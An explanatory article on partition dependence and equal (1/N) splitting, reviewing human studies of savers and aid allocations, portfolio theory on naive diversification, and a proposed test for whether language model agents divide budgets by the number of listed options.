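# Do language model agents split resources equally across the options they are shown?

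## How people split resources over the options they are given

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. A language model agent is a language model that makes decisions or takes actions for a user. Many of those decisions are allocations. For example, a company asks an agent to divide an advertising budget among five channels, a saver asks for a portfolio of funds, or an engineer has one agent share out tasks and computing time among several others. In each case the agent works from a list of options, called a menu, and whoever writes the menu decides how to present those options.

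Psychologists and economists have studied how people split resources across a list of options for more than thirty years. People tend to give each option the same amount, so how someone draws up the list affects where the money goes. This tendency is strong in some tasks and absent in others. The human studies provide the concepts and designs for testing an agent.

### One set of snacks, two lists

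An equal split, or 1/n rule, gives each of the n listed options the same share, so each of five options gets a fifth. Applying it requires knowing only the number of options. A partition is a way of grouping a fixed set of possibilities into listed options. Partition dependence is a change in the allocation caused only by a change in the grouping.

*Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior* (Williams, Zax and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with someone who buys six snacks for a film. The shop sells popcorn, peanuts and candy, and a buyer with no strong preference may well take two of each. If the same buyer thinks of the choice as salty or sweet, the split becomes three salty snacks and three candies, so the buyer takes one more candy than before although the shop sells the same snacks.

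Someone who likes all three snacks equally could reasonably choose two of each, so an equal split alone proves little. The extra candy is stronger evidence that the options shown affected the choice.

### Retirement savers and their menus

The best-known early evidence came from retirement saving. In an American 401(k) plan, the employer offers a list of investment funds, and each employee decides how to divide contributions among them. In 2001, the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported that some savers divide their money evenly across the funds, and that the proportion they put into stocks depends strongly on the proportion of stock funds offered. If so, two similar employees could end up with quite different portfolios because their employers listed different funds.

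That work relied mainly on experiments and on totals for whole plans. Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, used individual records from the fund company Vanguard, covering 572,157 savers in about 640 plans in 2001. The plans offered between 4 and 59 funds. Savers typically used between three and four funds regardless of how many were offered, and each additional fund offered was associated with about 0.01 more funds in use. Fewer than 0.5% of savers had money in every available fund, and even in plans with ten funds or fewer, about 1% did.

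People did often split their money evenly among the funds they had picked. Huberman and Jiang looked at savers who joined in 2001, whose balances still reflected their first choice, and counted a split as even if it was close to 1/n (for two funds, anything from 45–55 to 50–50). Of those who used two funds, 64% split evenly. People therefore seem to make a shortlist first and then divide equally within it, so anyone testing for an equal split has to know whether to count all the options offered or only those chosen.

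The share of stock funds on the menu had a small effect on how much money people put in stocks. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the share of money in stocks was about 1.8 points higher. The difference was 2.9 points in plans with up to ten funds and 0.6 points in larger plans, where it was not statistically different from zero.

Plan totals had suggested that the menu of funds affects savers' choices much more than individual data do. Huberman and Jiang compared random pairs of savers whose plans differed in their proportion of stock funds. The saver offered the higher proportion put the larger share into stocks 50% of the time, as would be expected by chance. When they compared whole plans instead, the figure rose to 58%. They reproduced this gap in a simulation where only 1% of savers copied the menu's proportions and everyone else ignored them. In plans of about 1,000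 people, averaging cancelled out individual tastes but not the effect of the few copiers, so the plan with more stock funds had the larger average share in stocks 59% of the time. Another possible explanation is that employers whose staff like stocks offer more stock funds.

This is a serious objection to the strong version of the claim, but it does not rule out a weaker one. The menu effect remained in short menus, and more than 95% of the plans in Benartzi and Thaler's data offered fewer than 12 funds. Huberman and Jiang point out that a short list may lack the fund a saver wants, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. An experiment that assigns the list at random can separate the two explanations, which pension records cannot do.

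### Even purchases, uneven holdings

People also split money equally in ordinary share trading, where no employer sets the menu. *Naïve Buying Diversification and Narrow Framing by Individual Investors* (Gathergood, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2023) studied customers of the British broker Barclays between April 2012 and June 2016. Customers bought two or more stocks on the same day on 261,585 occasions, and on 26.3% of these the amounts were within 2% of an equal split. The trading interface did not encourage this, since each purchase needed its own series of screens and none suggested an amount.

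These customers did not act as if they wanted an equal-weight portfolio, with the same amount in every asset. When they bought more of two stocks they already owned, the split of the new money clustered at 50/50, but the split of their resulting holdings did not. This was true even when the purchase was large enough to equalize the holdings. Purchases spread over several days of a week were split equally in 14.3% of cases, and those spread over several weeks of a month in 10%. The equal splits occur within a single decision, and people apparently ignore their earlier decisions.

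Some customers bought one company's stock together with a fund that tracks the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. In 21.7% of these purchases, customers split their money equally between the two, as though the fund were a single company. Gathergood and colleagues note that this split gives the single stock more than 14 times the weight of the largest company in the fund.

### Three does not go into 100

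Among the new savers in Huberman and Jiang's data, even splits were more common when the number of funds divided 100 without a remainder. The rate was 64% with two funds, 37.4% with four, 26.6% with five and 53.3% with ten, but only 17.9% with three and 1.3% with six. About a tenth of the savers with three funds chose an easier split, with half in one fund and a quarter in each of the other two.

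Equal splits of public budgets also dip when there are three categories. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked members of an Israeli internet panel for their ideal division of a national or municipal budget. With four categories, the most common answer was 25% each (128 respondents), followed by 40/20/20/20 (96). With three categories, the most common answer was 40/30/30 (445 respondents), followed by 50/25/25 (284). With five categories, 57 answers were 20% each.

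Rounding probably explains part of this. Someone who wants three equal shares in round numbers has ten points left over, and may add them to one category to get 40/30/30. Rounding can hardly explain 50/25/25, where one category gets twice as much as each of the others. The polls also did not present the same spending under two different groupings, so they cannot show whether the people who answered 25% each did so out of habit or because they wanted equal shares.

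### Experiments that change only the grouping

*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports six studies of partition dependence. In one, people proposed how to divide donations among five charity funds, one international and four local. When the five funds were listed side by side, the international fund got 21% on average, close to an equal split among five funds. When the four local funds were grouped under a "local" heading, it got 55%, close to an equal split between international and local. In another study, students spread free lunches over an academic year of four terms. Students who saw the two autumn terms on separate lines and the spring on one line put more lunches in the autumn than those who saw the reverse.

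In a study of university financial aid, graduate students said what percentage of the aid budget should go to families in each of six income brackets. One group saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it, while the other saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above. The first group gave 95.9% of the money to families earning up to $75,000, and the second gave them 47.7%.

In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated this study at Wesleyan University, where the admissions policy had been publicly debated since 2013 and many of the participants received aid themselves. The 121 participants read that the university would spend $42.6 million on aid and that they should feel free to answer 0% or 100% for any bracket. The results were almost the same as in 2005, even though people with firm views should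 be harder to sway. Participants allocated 94.7% to the poorer families under one grouping and 49.4% under the other.

| Line on the list | Five brackets for poorer families | Mean share of aid | Five brackets for richer families | Mean share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to $15,000 | 32.6% | up to $75,000 | 49.4% |
| 2 | $15,000–30,000 | 22.6% | $75,000–85,000 | 22.5% |
| 3 | $30,000–45,000 | 17.5% | $85,000–100,000 | 13.7% |
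| 4 | $45,000–60,000 | 13.2% | $100,000–120,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | $60,000–75,000 | 8.8% | $120,000–145,000 | 4.7% |
| 6 | over $75,000 | 5.3% | over $145,000 | 2.2% |

The second line received nearly the same share whether it stood for families with incomes of $15,000 to $30,000 (22.6%) or $75,000 to $85,000 (22.5%).

Participants in the first experiment might have taken the brackets as a hint from the university about who needed aid, so Xing and colleagues ran a second one. They showed both lists to all 98 participants, and the last digit of each person's student number decided which list to fill in. This made it clear that the brackets were arbitrary, but the poorer families still got 93.0% under one grouping and 51.7% under the other. The samples are fairly small, but the effect is so large that this matters little.

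Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, found the effect in people's views on how wealth should be distributed. They asked 165 Americans to give the ideal distribution across five groups of the population. On average, participants gave the richest fifth 27% of the wealth when it was listed as one group, and 48% when it was split into three groups and others were merged to keep the total at five. In a further study, 475 people first saw how wealth is actually distributed between the richer and poorer halves of the country. The grouping still affected their answers, and the ideal share for the richer half rose from 66% when it was shown as two groups to 73% when it was shown as five.

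Other tasks have shown no reliable effect of grouping. Fox, Ratner and Lieb also reported that people's choice of candies depended on how the experimenters arranged them in bowls, but Xing and colleagues describe three later attempts, one with closely matched methods, that found no such effect. Williams and colleagues gave adults 12 food tokens to share fairly among four kinds of zoo animal. Two kinds had a box each and the other two shared a box. An equal split by animal would put six tokens in total in the two single boxes, while an equal split by box would put eight. The adults averaged 6.16. With only five tokens, which nobody can divide evenly by animal or by box, adults again showed no effect, whereas children between 3 and 11 favoured the single boxes. Adults may resist the grouping when they can easily see the natural units, which income brackets don't have.

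### Starting even and adjusting too little

The usual explanation is that people start by dividing the money equally among the listed options, then move some towards the options they think deserve more, but stop too soon. Their final allocation therefore falls between the even split and the allocation they want, and a single weight between 0 and 1 can express how strongly the even split influences the result. Regrouping the options changes the even split, which shifts the final allocation in the same direction but by less.

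Bogard and colleagues add that splitting resources equally across the listed groups does harm only when people fail to allow for the size of each group, such as when they treat a group with 1% of the population much like a group with 40%.

If this account is right, people who know what they want should adjust further, but the evidence for that is mixed. Fox and colleagues found weaker partition dependence among people with more experience of the options and among those with stronger preferences. At Wesleyan, however, the brackets influenced students who received financial aid about as much as they influenced other students.

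An even starting point is also unlikely to be the only mechanism. Xing and colleagues describe a study in which health-care providers read about a patient and picked a treatment. The providers were less likely to pick an aggressive treatment when the aggressive options were listed together on one line than when each had its own line. An even starting point cannot be the direct cause of this difference, because a provider who picks one treatment has nothing to split.

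The financial aid figures also don't fit a mix of a fixed view of what poorer families deserve and an equal split over the six brackets. The equal split alone would give those families 83% of the budget under one grouping and 17% under the other, but participants gave them 94.7% and 49.4%. For a mix to produce both figures, participants would have to believe that poorer families deserve about 119% of the budget, which is impossible. The table suggests a simpler pattern, in which participants put the most money on the first line and less on each line below, whichever families the lines stood for. The brackets seem to have changed participants' idea of need as well as the equal split they started from.

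## Deciding when an equal split is a mistake and what it costs

An equal split is sometimes the best answer. Before judging an agent, a tester has to work out the best split given the information the agent had, and how much worse an equal split would do. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether an agent that gives 20% to each of five options did so out of habit or calculated correctly.

### Spend until the last unit earns the same everywhere

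Most budgets have diminishing returns. The first £1,000 spent on an advertising channel usually brings in more customers than the tenth. The standard rule in economics is to put each further unit of money wherever it will earn most. The last unit then earns the same in every option that receives money, because if it earned more in one option than in another, moving a unit across would raise the total. An option should get nothing if even its first unit would earn less than the last unit spent elsewhere.

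Suppose two projects share a budget of 100. The first returns 3√x when it receives x, and the second returns √y when it receives y. One more unit earns 3/(2√x) in the first project and 1/(2√y) in the second. The total return is highest when these are equal, which happens when x is nine times y. The best split is therefore 90/10, which returns 31.6. An equal split returns 28.3, about 11% less.

If the first project returns only 1.2√x and the second returns √y, the best split is 59/41 and an equal split loses about 0.4%. The table shows how the loss changes as the first project improves and the second stays the same.

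| First project returns | Best split | Return from best split | Return from equal split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2√x | 59/41 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0.4% |
| 1.5√x | 69/31 | 18.0 | 17.7 | 1.9% |
| 2√x | 80/20 | 22.4 | 21.2 | 5.1% |
| 3√x | 90/10 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 10.6% |
| 5√x | 96/4 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 16.8% |

When the projects differ only slightly, an equal split loses very little, because near the best split the last unit earns almost the same in both projects and moving money between them hardly changes the total return. With square-root returns and any number of projects, an equal split earns exactly 1/√(1 + c²) of the best possible return, where c is the standard deviation of the projects' multipliers (here 3 and 1) divided by their average. For small differences, the fraction lost is therefore about c²/2. The loss is large only when the options differ a lot, so equal splits in a test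 with near-identical options do almost no harm.

Square-root returns also reduce the loss from an equal split, because the first unit given to any project earns a great deal, so every project should get something. Suppose instead that the first unit earns 10 in one project and 4 in the other, and that each further unit earns 0.05 less than the one before. With a budget of 100 units, even the last unit earns about 5 in the better project, which is more than the first unit would earn in the weaker one, so the weaker project should get nothing. Putting all 100 into the better project returns 750, while an equal split returns 575, or 23% less. The weaker project should get money only when the budget exceeds 120.

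The rule works only when returns diminish. If a project produces nothing until it has received 60, giving it 50 wastes the money, so the tester has to compare the total returns of whole allocations instead of the return on the last unit.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat in investing

The returns in the examples above are known, but investors have to estimate them and also care about risk. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz published the classic method for calculating the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk, using estimates of each asset's expected return and of how the assets move together. A common measure of that balance is the Sharpe ratio, which is the portfolio's average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility of that excess return.

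In *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) proves a counterpart to the rule about the last unit. A portfolio has the highest possible Sharpe ratio exactly when each asset's expected return above the risk-free rate is proportional to its covariance with the whole portfolio, which means that every asset has the same expected extra return per unit of risk it adds. Equal weights can meet this condition even when the assets differ. For example, one asset may add twice as much risk as another if its expected extra return is also twice as high.

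Such an exact match practically never happens. But Noguer i Alonso also proves that when expected returns deviate slightly from the condition, the loss grows only with the square of the gap, and sums this up as "never optimal, rarely costly". "Never optimal" is a theorem, but "rarely costly" depends on how close real markets come to the condition, which can't be proved mathematically.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), the best-known evidence on real markets, compared the equal-weight portfolio with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split. They included Markowitz's method and many attempts to fix it, such as pulling extreme estimates towards an average, minimising risk without considering expected returns, or banning bets on falling prices.

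The monthly Sharpe ratios below are from DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), a draft of the same paper. In the "hindsight" column, Markowitz's method used the whole data set, including the months on which it was scored. In the last column, it used only the previous 120 months to choose each month's portfolio, as a real investor would have to. The draft omits the seventh data set because its results were almost the same as those for the 21 assets.

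| Data | Assets | Equal weights | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 11 | 0.188 | 0.385 | 0.079 |
| US industries | 11 | 0.135 | 0.212 | −0.036 |
| National stock markets | 9 | 0.128 | 0.209 | −0.072 |
| US market and two stock strategies | 3 | 0.224 | 0.285 | 0.219 |
| US stocks by size and value, plus the market | 21 | 0.162 | 0.510 | −0.068 |
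| The same stocks, plus four strategies | 24 | 0.175 | 0.536 | −0.003 |

Optimising with hindsight would have roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio of equal weights for US sectors and tripled it for the two largest sets. These figures overstate the benefit of optimising, but they suggest that equal weights were noticeably worse than the best portfolio. Investors couldn't get this gain because their estimates were too inaccurate.

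DeMiguel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two assets that each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20% and move almost in step (a correlation of 0.99). The best split is 50/50. If an investor overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, at 9%, Markowitz's method produces an absurd portfolio with 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing and selling the second asset to buy more of the first.

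DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that an optimiser would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split across 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50, which is 250 and 500 years. People often repeat these figures without their assumptions. In the simplest case, where investors know the risks and have to estimate only the expected returns, the formula in the draft for the number of months is N/(S² − E²), where N is the number of assets, S is the best achievable monthly Sharpe ratio and E is the ratio for equal weights. The 3,000 months come from setting S to 0.15 and E to 0.12, which leaves very little to gain from optimising. With S at 0.40 and E at 0.20, the optimiser would need about 210 months, or 17 years, for the same 25 assets.

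Equal weights also do not always perform best. In the draft, a portfolio that minimised risk without betting on falling prices had a Sharpe ratio of 0.358 on the 24 assets, about twice that of equal weights. DeMiguel and colleagues say that optimisers should do better when there are few assets, a long history and a large gap between the best portfolio and the equal one. They propose equal weights as a benchmark rather than as advice, and language models' portfolios can be judged against it too.

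Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* describes the dispute that followed. Kritzman, Page and Turkington objected in 2010 that nobody would use a short run of recent returns as a forecast. In February 2009, for example, the previous five years implied a return of −5.66% on large American stocks. When they used longer histories, or even rough but plausible guesses, optimised portfolios beat equal weights. On the other side, Hsu and colleagues argued in 2018 that nearly all papers claiming a win for optimisation suffer from data snooping, where researchers have already seen the data on which they test their methods. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

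*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights give the lowest possible risk exactly when every option adds the same amount of risk to an equal mix. The researchers tested this by combining 13 forecasts of the American stock market's return into one, rather than by building portfolios of assets. Their method blends equal and optimised weights in proportions based on recent data. In one set-up, equal weights made up more than 90% of the blend in 66% of the one-month forecasts and 85% of the three-month forecasts. For forecasts one or two years ahead, optimised weights did better. This fits the estimation-error explanation, since short-run forecasts are mostly noise and there is little to learn about which one deserves more weight.

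Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, compared equal weights with the market portfolio, which holds each company in proportion to its total value. They used the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, from 1995 to 2024. After trading costs, $1,000 grew to about $25,300 with equal weights and $22,300 in the market portfolio. But equal weights were more volatile, and their yearly Sharpe ratio was slightly lower (0.58 against 0.61). They fell behind when a few companies came to dominate the market, as in the dot-com bubble and the current AI boom. In a smaller comparison of funds exposed to Taiwan between 2019 and 2025, *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026) also reports that equal weights grew most, while a minimum-risk portfolio grew less but more smoothly. In both cases, whether equal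 weights were the better choice depends on how much the investor minds risk.

### Three defences of an equal split

Someone with no information that distinguishes the options has no reason to favour any of them. *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* (2016) traces the first formal proof to the economist Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1967 that dividing money equally among independent investments with identical prospects leaves the average gain unchanged and minimizes the variance of the gain. Noguer i Alonso proves that if swapping the assets' names would not change an investor's beliefs, equal weights are best whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

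This defence fails once the menu contains useful information. An agent that has read that one advertising channel brought in three times as many customers per pound as another can't justify an equal split by ignorance. The defence also depends on diminishing returns or a dislike of risk. If the agent has 100 units to spend and two identical projects each need 60 to produce anything, funding one at random is better than giving each 50.

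A second defence of an equal split, borrowed from investing, is that the agent has information but can't trust it. *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026) proves that a portfolio built to withstand the worst case moves towards equal weights as uncertainty about returns grows without limit. With ordinary uncertainty, it is usually sensible to move only part of the way towards equal weights, as Feng and colleagues' blend does.

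The two-project example shows how large the estimation error must be for this defence to hold. If the first project really returns 1.2√x but the agent estimates 1.5√x, the agent would choose 69/31 and earn 15.53, slightly less than the 15.56 from an equal split. If the project really returns 3√x, no overestimate of it can make the agent earn less than an equal split, because even putting all 100 into it returns 30, compared with 28.3. Estimation error can therefore justify ignoring small differences in returns, but it is a poor reason to ignore large ones, and it doesn't apply when the task states the returns exactly.

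The remaining defence of an equal split is fairness, which doesn't depend on forecasts. When the options are people with equal claims, such as three children sharing an inheritance, an equal split may be fair, and a tester who scores it by total return is using the wrong benchmark. But many menus list options that aren't people. Funds and advertising channels have no claims of their own, and an equal split between groups can be unequal for the people in them. If three departments have 10, 20 and 70 staff, an equal split by department gives each person in the smallest seven times as much as each person in the largest. People's claims can also differ, because one person needs more or has done more of the work.

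### The same rule gives different answers to the same problem

All these defences assume that someone has already decided what counts as one option. Collins asks how an investor should divide money among two bonds and three stocks. An equal split across the five assets puts 60% in stocks, while an equal split between bonds and stocks puts 50% there. The same rule gives two answers for the same assets, and they can't both be right. An investor can't choose between them by pleading ignorance, because someone who knows nothing about the five assets also knows nothing about the two groups.

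Under an equal split, the menu's writer can make an option's share as small as they like by dividing the alternatives into more lines. An option listed beside one alternative gets half the money. If the writer divides that alternative into nine lines, the first option gets a tenth, although nothing about it has changed. *Optimising portfolio diversification and dimensionality* (2019) discusses duplication invariance, the requirement that listing an asset twice should not change the portfolio. An equal split fails this requirement because, with two assets, listing one of them twice raises its share from a half to two-thirds.

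The loss from an equal split also depends on how the menu lists the projects. In the earlier example, with projects worth 3√x and √y, an equal split loses about 11%. If the menu breaks the better project into three lines that all fund the same work, an equal split over the four lines gives that project 75 and loses only 2%. If the menu breaks up the weaker project instead, the better one gets 25 and the loss is 25%. Whoever writes the menu therefore determines how an agent that always splits evenly divides its budget, and a seller can get a larger share by listing one product under several names.

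Splitting money equally across the listed lines is sometimes reasonable, because a manager who gives a project three lines may think it deserves more money. But this reason depends on what the manager intended, so it should no longer affect the split once the agent learns that the grouping is arbitrary. In Xing and colleagues' second experiment, the income brackets swayed people even after they learned the grouping was arbitrary.

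## Designing a test that detects equal splitting

A single equal split can't show whether an agent judged the options equally good or only divided by the number of options listed. A test can distinguish the two by presenting the same underlying choices as a different number of options, because an agent that allocates by merit has no reason to change its allocation.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a task whose best split the tester can calculate.
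2. Write two or more menus that cover the same possibilities but group them differently.
3. Randomise the order of the lines and their labels.
4. Collect allocations, starting a new conversation for each one.
5. Measure how close the allocations are to an equal split, and how far they move when the menu changes.
6. Give the same items to people.

### Two menus for one decision

The two projects from the previous section, with returns of 3√x and √y, make a convenient task. The prompt states both formulas, so the agent has no uncertainty about the returns. The first menu lists the better project on three lines and the weaker one on one line, and the second menu reverses this. The prompt explains that all of a project's lines pay into the same account, so only the project's total matters. The best split is 90/10 under both menus, but an agent that splits equally across the lines would give the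 better project 75% under the first menu and 25% under the second.

Two control tasks are worth adding. In the first, the projects are identical and each has the same number of lines, so an equal split is correct and an agent that avoids it has some other problem. In the second, one project returns nothing, so the agent should give it no resources.

A test for partition dependence only needs to measure how an agent's split changes between menus. It doesn't require a known best split, so it can also include realistic tasks with no agreed answer, such as dividing a charity's budget.

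### Three measures

The equal-split rate is the percentage of allocations in which every option gets exactly the same amount. It is easy to understand but strict, since 26/25/25/24 doesn't count. It also misses an agent that picks two funds out of ten and puts half in each, as many of Huberman and Jiang's pension savers did. A second rate, calculated over only the options that received money, counts these splits.

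Total variation distance is the share of the budget that must move to turn one allocation into another. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two allocations. An allocation of 40/30/10/10/10 differs from the equal split by 20, 10, 10, 10 and 10 points, so the distance is 30%. The largest possible distance from an equal split is 50% with two options and 80% with five, so distances are hard to compare across menus of different lengths. The same calculation gives the distance from the best split. In the two-project task, 70/30 is 20% from both the equal split and the best one.

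The pull towards equality, λ, needs at least two menus. It measures the habit, described earlier, of starting from an even split and adjusting too little, which *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* also reports in people's estimates of probabilities. A simple model of it is:

share = λ × share of menu slots + (1 − λ) × judged merit

Suppose stocks fill one of the four lines on a menu and the agent puts 42.5% of the money in stocks. It may have ignored the menu and judged that stocks merit 42.5%, or it may have judged that they merit more and moved towards the 25% that an equal split would give them. On a second menu, stocks fill three of the four lines, and the agent puts 67.5% in them. Stocks' share of the lines has risen by 50 percentage points and their share of the money by 25, so λ = 25/50 = 0.5. On the first menu, the equal split contributes half of 25%, or 12.5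 points. The other 30 points are half of the judged merit, so the judged merit of stocks is 60%.

This calculation assumes that the agent's opinion of stocks is the same under both menus. A third menu, with stocks on two of the four lines, can check that. The model predicts 55% for this menu, and a clearly different answer means that a single λ doesn't describe the agent. An impossible value for merit, such as the 119% that the Wesleyan financial aid figures implied, is another warning sign.

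An average can also hide a mixture of two habits. If half of the answers are exact equal splits and the other half put 60% in stocks whatever the menu, the averages are again 42.5% and 67.5%. The equal-split rate distinguishes this mixture, where it is about 50%, from the case where every answer is a compromise between an equal split and 60% in stocks, where it is zero.

λ doesn't measure cost. In the two-project task, an agent with a λ of 0.5 and an otherwise correct view of the projects gives the better one 82.5 under the first menu and 57.5 under the second. It loses 0.6% of the best possible return in the first case and 7.4% in the second.

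The straight-line formula is only one possible model. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) models a person who wants to report something close to their real belief but also prefers to stay noncommittal, and shows how to recover the belief from the reports. In a simple version of this trade-off, each line's share is proportional to its merit raised to a power between 0 and 1. A worthless line then gets nothing, whereas the straight-line model with a λ of 0.5 gives it 12.5% on a four-line menu. The control task with a worthless project can therefore show which formula fits better.

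The choice of formula hardly matters for the stock figures, since both formulas give a merit of about 60% if the lines within each group are equally good. For the Wesleyan figures, the power formula gives more than 99.99% instead of an impossible 119%, but this is not much more believable.

### Listing one option twice

The simplest regrouping repeats an option. Suppose a menu offers funds A, B, C and D, and the tester adds a fifth line that is clearly labeled as also paying into fund A. The total allocated to A across both lines should stay the same. An agent that splits equally across the lines raises it from 25% to 40%, and in general the model predicts a rise of 15λ percentage points.

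A λ of 0.5 moves A's total by only 7.5 points, compared with 25 points in the stock example, so the tester needs more data to detect a weak tendency to split equally. The extra line also makes the menu longer, which may have its own effects. Comparing the menu A, A, B, C with A, B, B, C helps with both problems, because each has four lines and A's total should differ by 25λ points, or 12.5 points when λ is 0.5.

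An agent may sensibly put all the money it gives fund A on one of A's two lines, so the tester has to add the lines together before measuring anything. The agent may also recognize such an obvious test, which is a reason to run a disguised version where the duplicates have different names but their descriptions show that they are the same fund.

The closest published experiment on language models concerns evidence instead of money. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave six publicly available models the same content divided into different numbers of records. Splitting the content into more records raised its weight in the models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging records lowered it by 9 to 32. Splitting still raised the weight in all 16 comparisons with the number of slots fixed at six, so the length of the list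 can't be the whole explanation. This makes a similar effect on budgets plausible, but an agent could easily weigh evidence badly and still divide money well.

### When the grouping is a hint

As the previous section noted, an agent that follows the menu may be taking a reasonable hint about what the menu's writer intended.

People do read menus this way. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, asked 154 people to pick one item from menus of holidays, outings and desserts. Three items had a line each, and three others shared a line. People chose an item 36 percentage points more often when its group had separate lines, and they guessed that such items were 23 points more popular with others. In a further study of 302 people, the effect on choices was 41 points among those who saw the menu first and 29 points among those who had already estimated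 how popular each group was. So the hint about popularity explains part of the effect, but much of the effect remained after the researchers tried to block that hint.

The prompt can remove the hint by showing both groupings and saying that a random draw chose between them, much as in Xing and colleagues' second experiment. The tester should also run the test without this explanation. If λ is lower when the agent knows the grouping is arbitrary, the drop is roughly the part of λ that came from the agent treating the menu as advice, and the rest is much harder to defend.

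It also helps to ask the agent, in a separate conversation with no menu, what share stocks as a whole should get. An answer of 60% supports the merit calculated from the two menus, while an answer of 40% means the λ model is probably wrong for this agent.

### Order and labels

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on choices between similar job candidates and between paint colours for a child's room. When given two options, the models tended to choose the first if the options were good and the second if they were poor. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one in a list of three plain colours when its temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, was zero.

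Averaging can turn a position habit into an apparent equal split. Suppose an agent always gives 70 to the first line and 30 to the second. If the tester shows both orders equally often and averages the answers, each option gets 50, even though the agent never split anything equally. The tester should therefore calculate the equal-split rate and the distances for each answer before averaging. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, give the same warning about shopping agents, where a habit of choosing the first product averages out to a 50% rate that looks like indifference.

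Yin and colleagues distinguish indifference from what they call a fragile preference, which the order of the options can reverse. Suppose a model values one colour at 5 and another at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever is listed first. At zero temperature it always picks the first one listed, so across both orders it picks each colour half the time. If the value of the first one listed then varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, the model picks the better colour 62.5% of the time across both orders. In eight of their twelve combinations of model and colour quality, raising the temperature revealed a preference that the effect of position had hidden. An agent that splits 50/50 on average may likewise prefer one of the options.

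How strongly models favour early options varies between models. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the models on average recommended the fifth hotel in a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. Position had little effect on most of them, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when choosing materials from a long list, picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries. Gemma 4 31B chose from a wider part of the list, and the pattern was much weaker when the models saw small batches. According to *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models from several families favoured early options more as the list grew. Menus with the same number of lines are therefore safer to compare.

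The test should randomise labels separately from the options' content and order. Yin and colleagues balanced the résumés and the order in their comparisons, but Claude 3 Haiku still chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" 64% of the time. Neutral codes remove the effect of names but not the tendency to choose by position. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model picked the first image in 51.8% of cases when the images had meaningless two-character codes, compared with 27.8% expected by chance.

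Four orders are enough to put each of four lines in every position once. The position of a grouped line should also vary. In the study of holidays and desserts, the effect of grouping on people's choices was 50 points when the grouped line came last and 24 when it came first.

### Collecting the answers

The agent should write down its own amounts. Some experiments instead offer a list of splits from 0/100 to 100/0, which puts 50/50 in the middle. An agent that tends to choose the middle item would then appear to split equally.

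Rounding can hide a weak tendency to split equally. If an agent answers in steps of five percentage points, a λ of 0.1 in the duplicate-fund test may not show up, since it shifts fund A's share by only 1.5 points. Asking for whole pounds out of £1,200 helps, although the agent may still choose round percentages. That total also allows an exact equal split across two, three, four, five or six options. Using menus that differ a lot, such as one with a single stock line and another with three, helps more than using a finer scale.

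The test should also report the proportion of invalid answers, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) recommend in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. This is especially important here because equal shares are easy to add up. If an agent makes more arithmetic mistakes with uneven splits, discarding every answer with a wrong total will overstate how often it splits equally.

Wang and colleagues also advise asking a series of questions within one conversation, as experimenters do with people. That suits a comparison with human experiments, but a new conversation for each menu is better for this test. An agent that can see its earlier answers may copy them or, if it has seen both menus, make its answers agree.

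A tester with a fixed budget learns more from 50 different tasks with 20 answers each than from one task with 1,000 answers, because repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent pieces of evidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 consistently opened exactly half of the boxes in a gambling game, but more repeats of that game would show little about how it gambles elsewhere. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on seven models, including GPT-4o, but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories. They therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling the pairs, and warn that with six pairs the margins may still be too narrow.

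The tester also has to decide whether to measure how the agent divides new money or the holdings that result. Suppose an agent manages £600 in one fund and £200 in another and receives £400 more. Splitting the new money equally produces holdings of £800 and £400. Making the holdings equal means putting all £400 in the second fund, which looks like an unequal split if the test records only the purchase. The share traders that Gathergood and colleagues studied equalised their purchases but not their holdings, so a test that records only the final portfolio could miss equal splitting.

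### Using the same items with people

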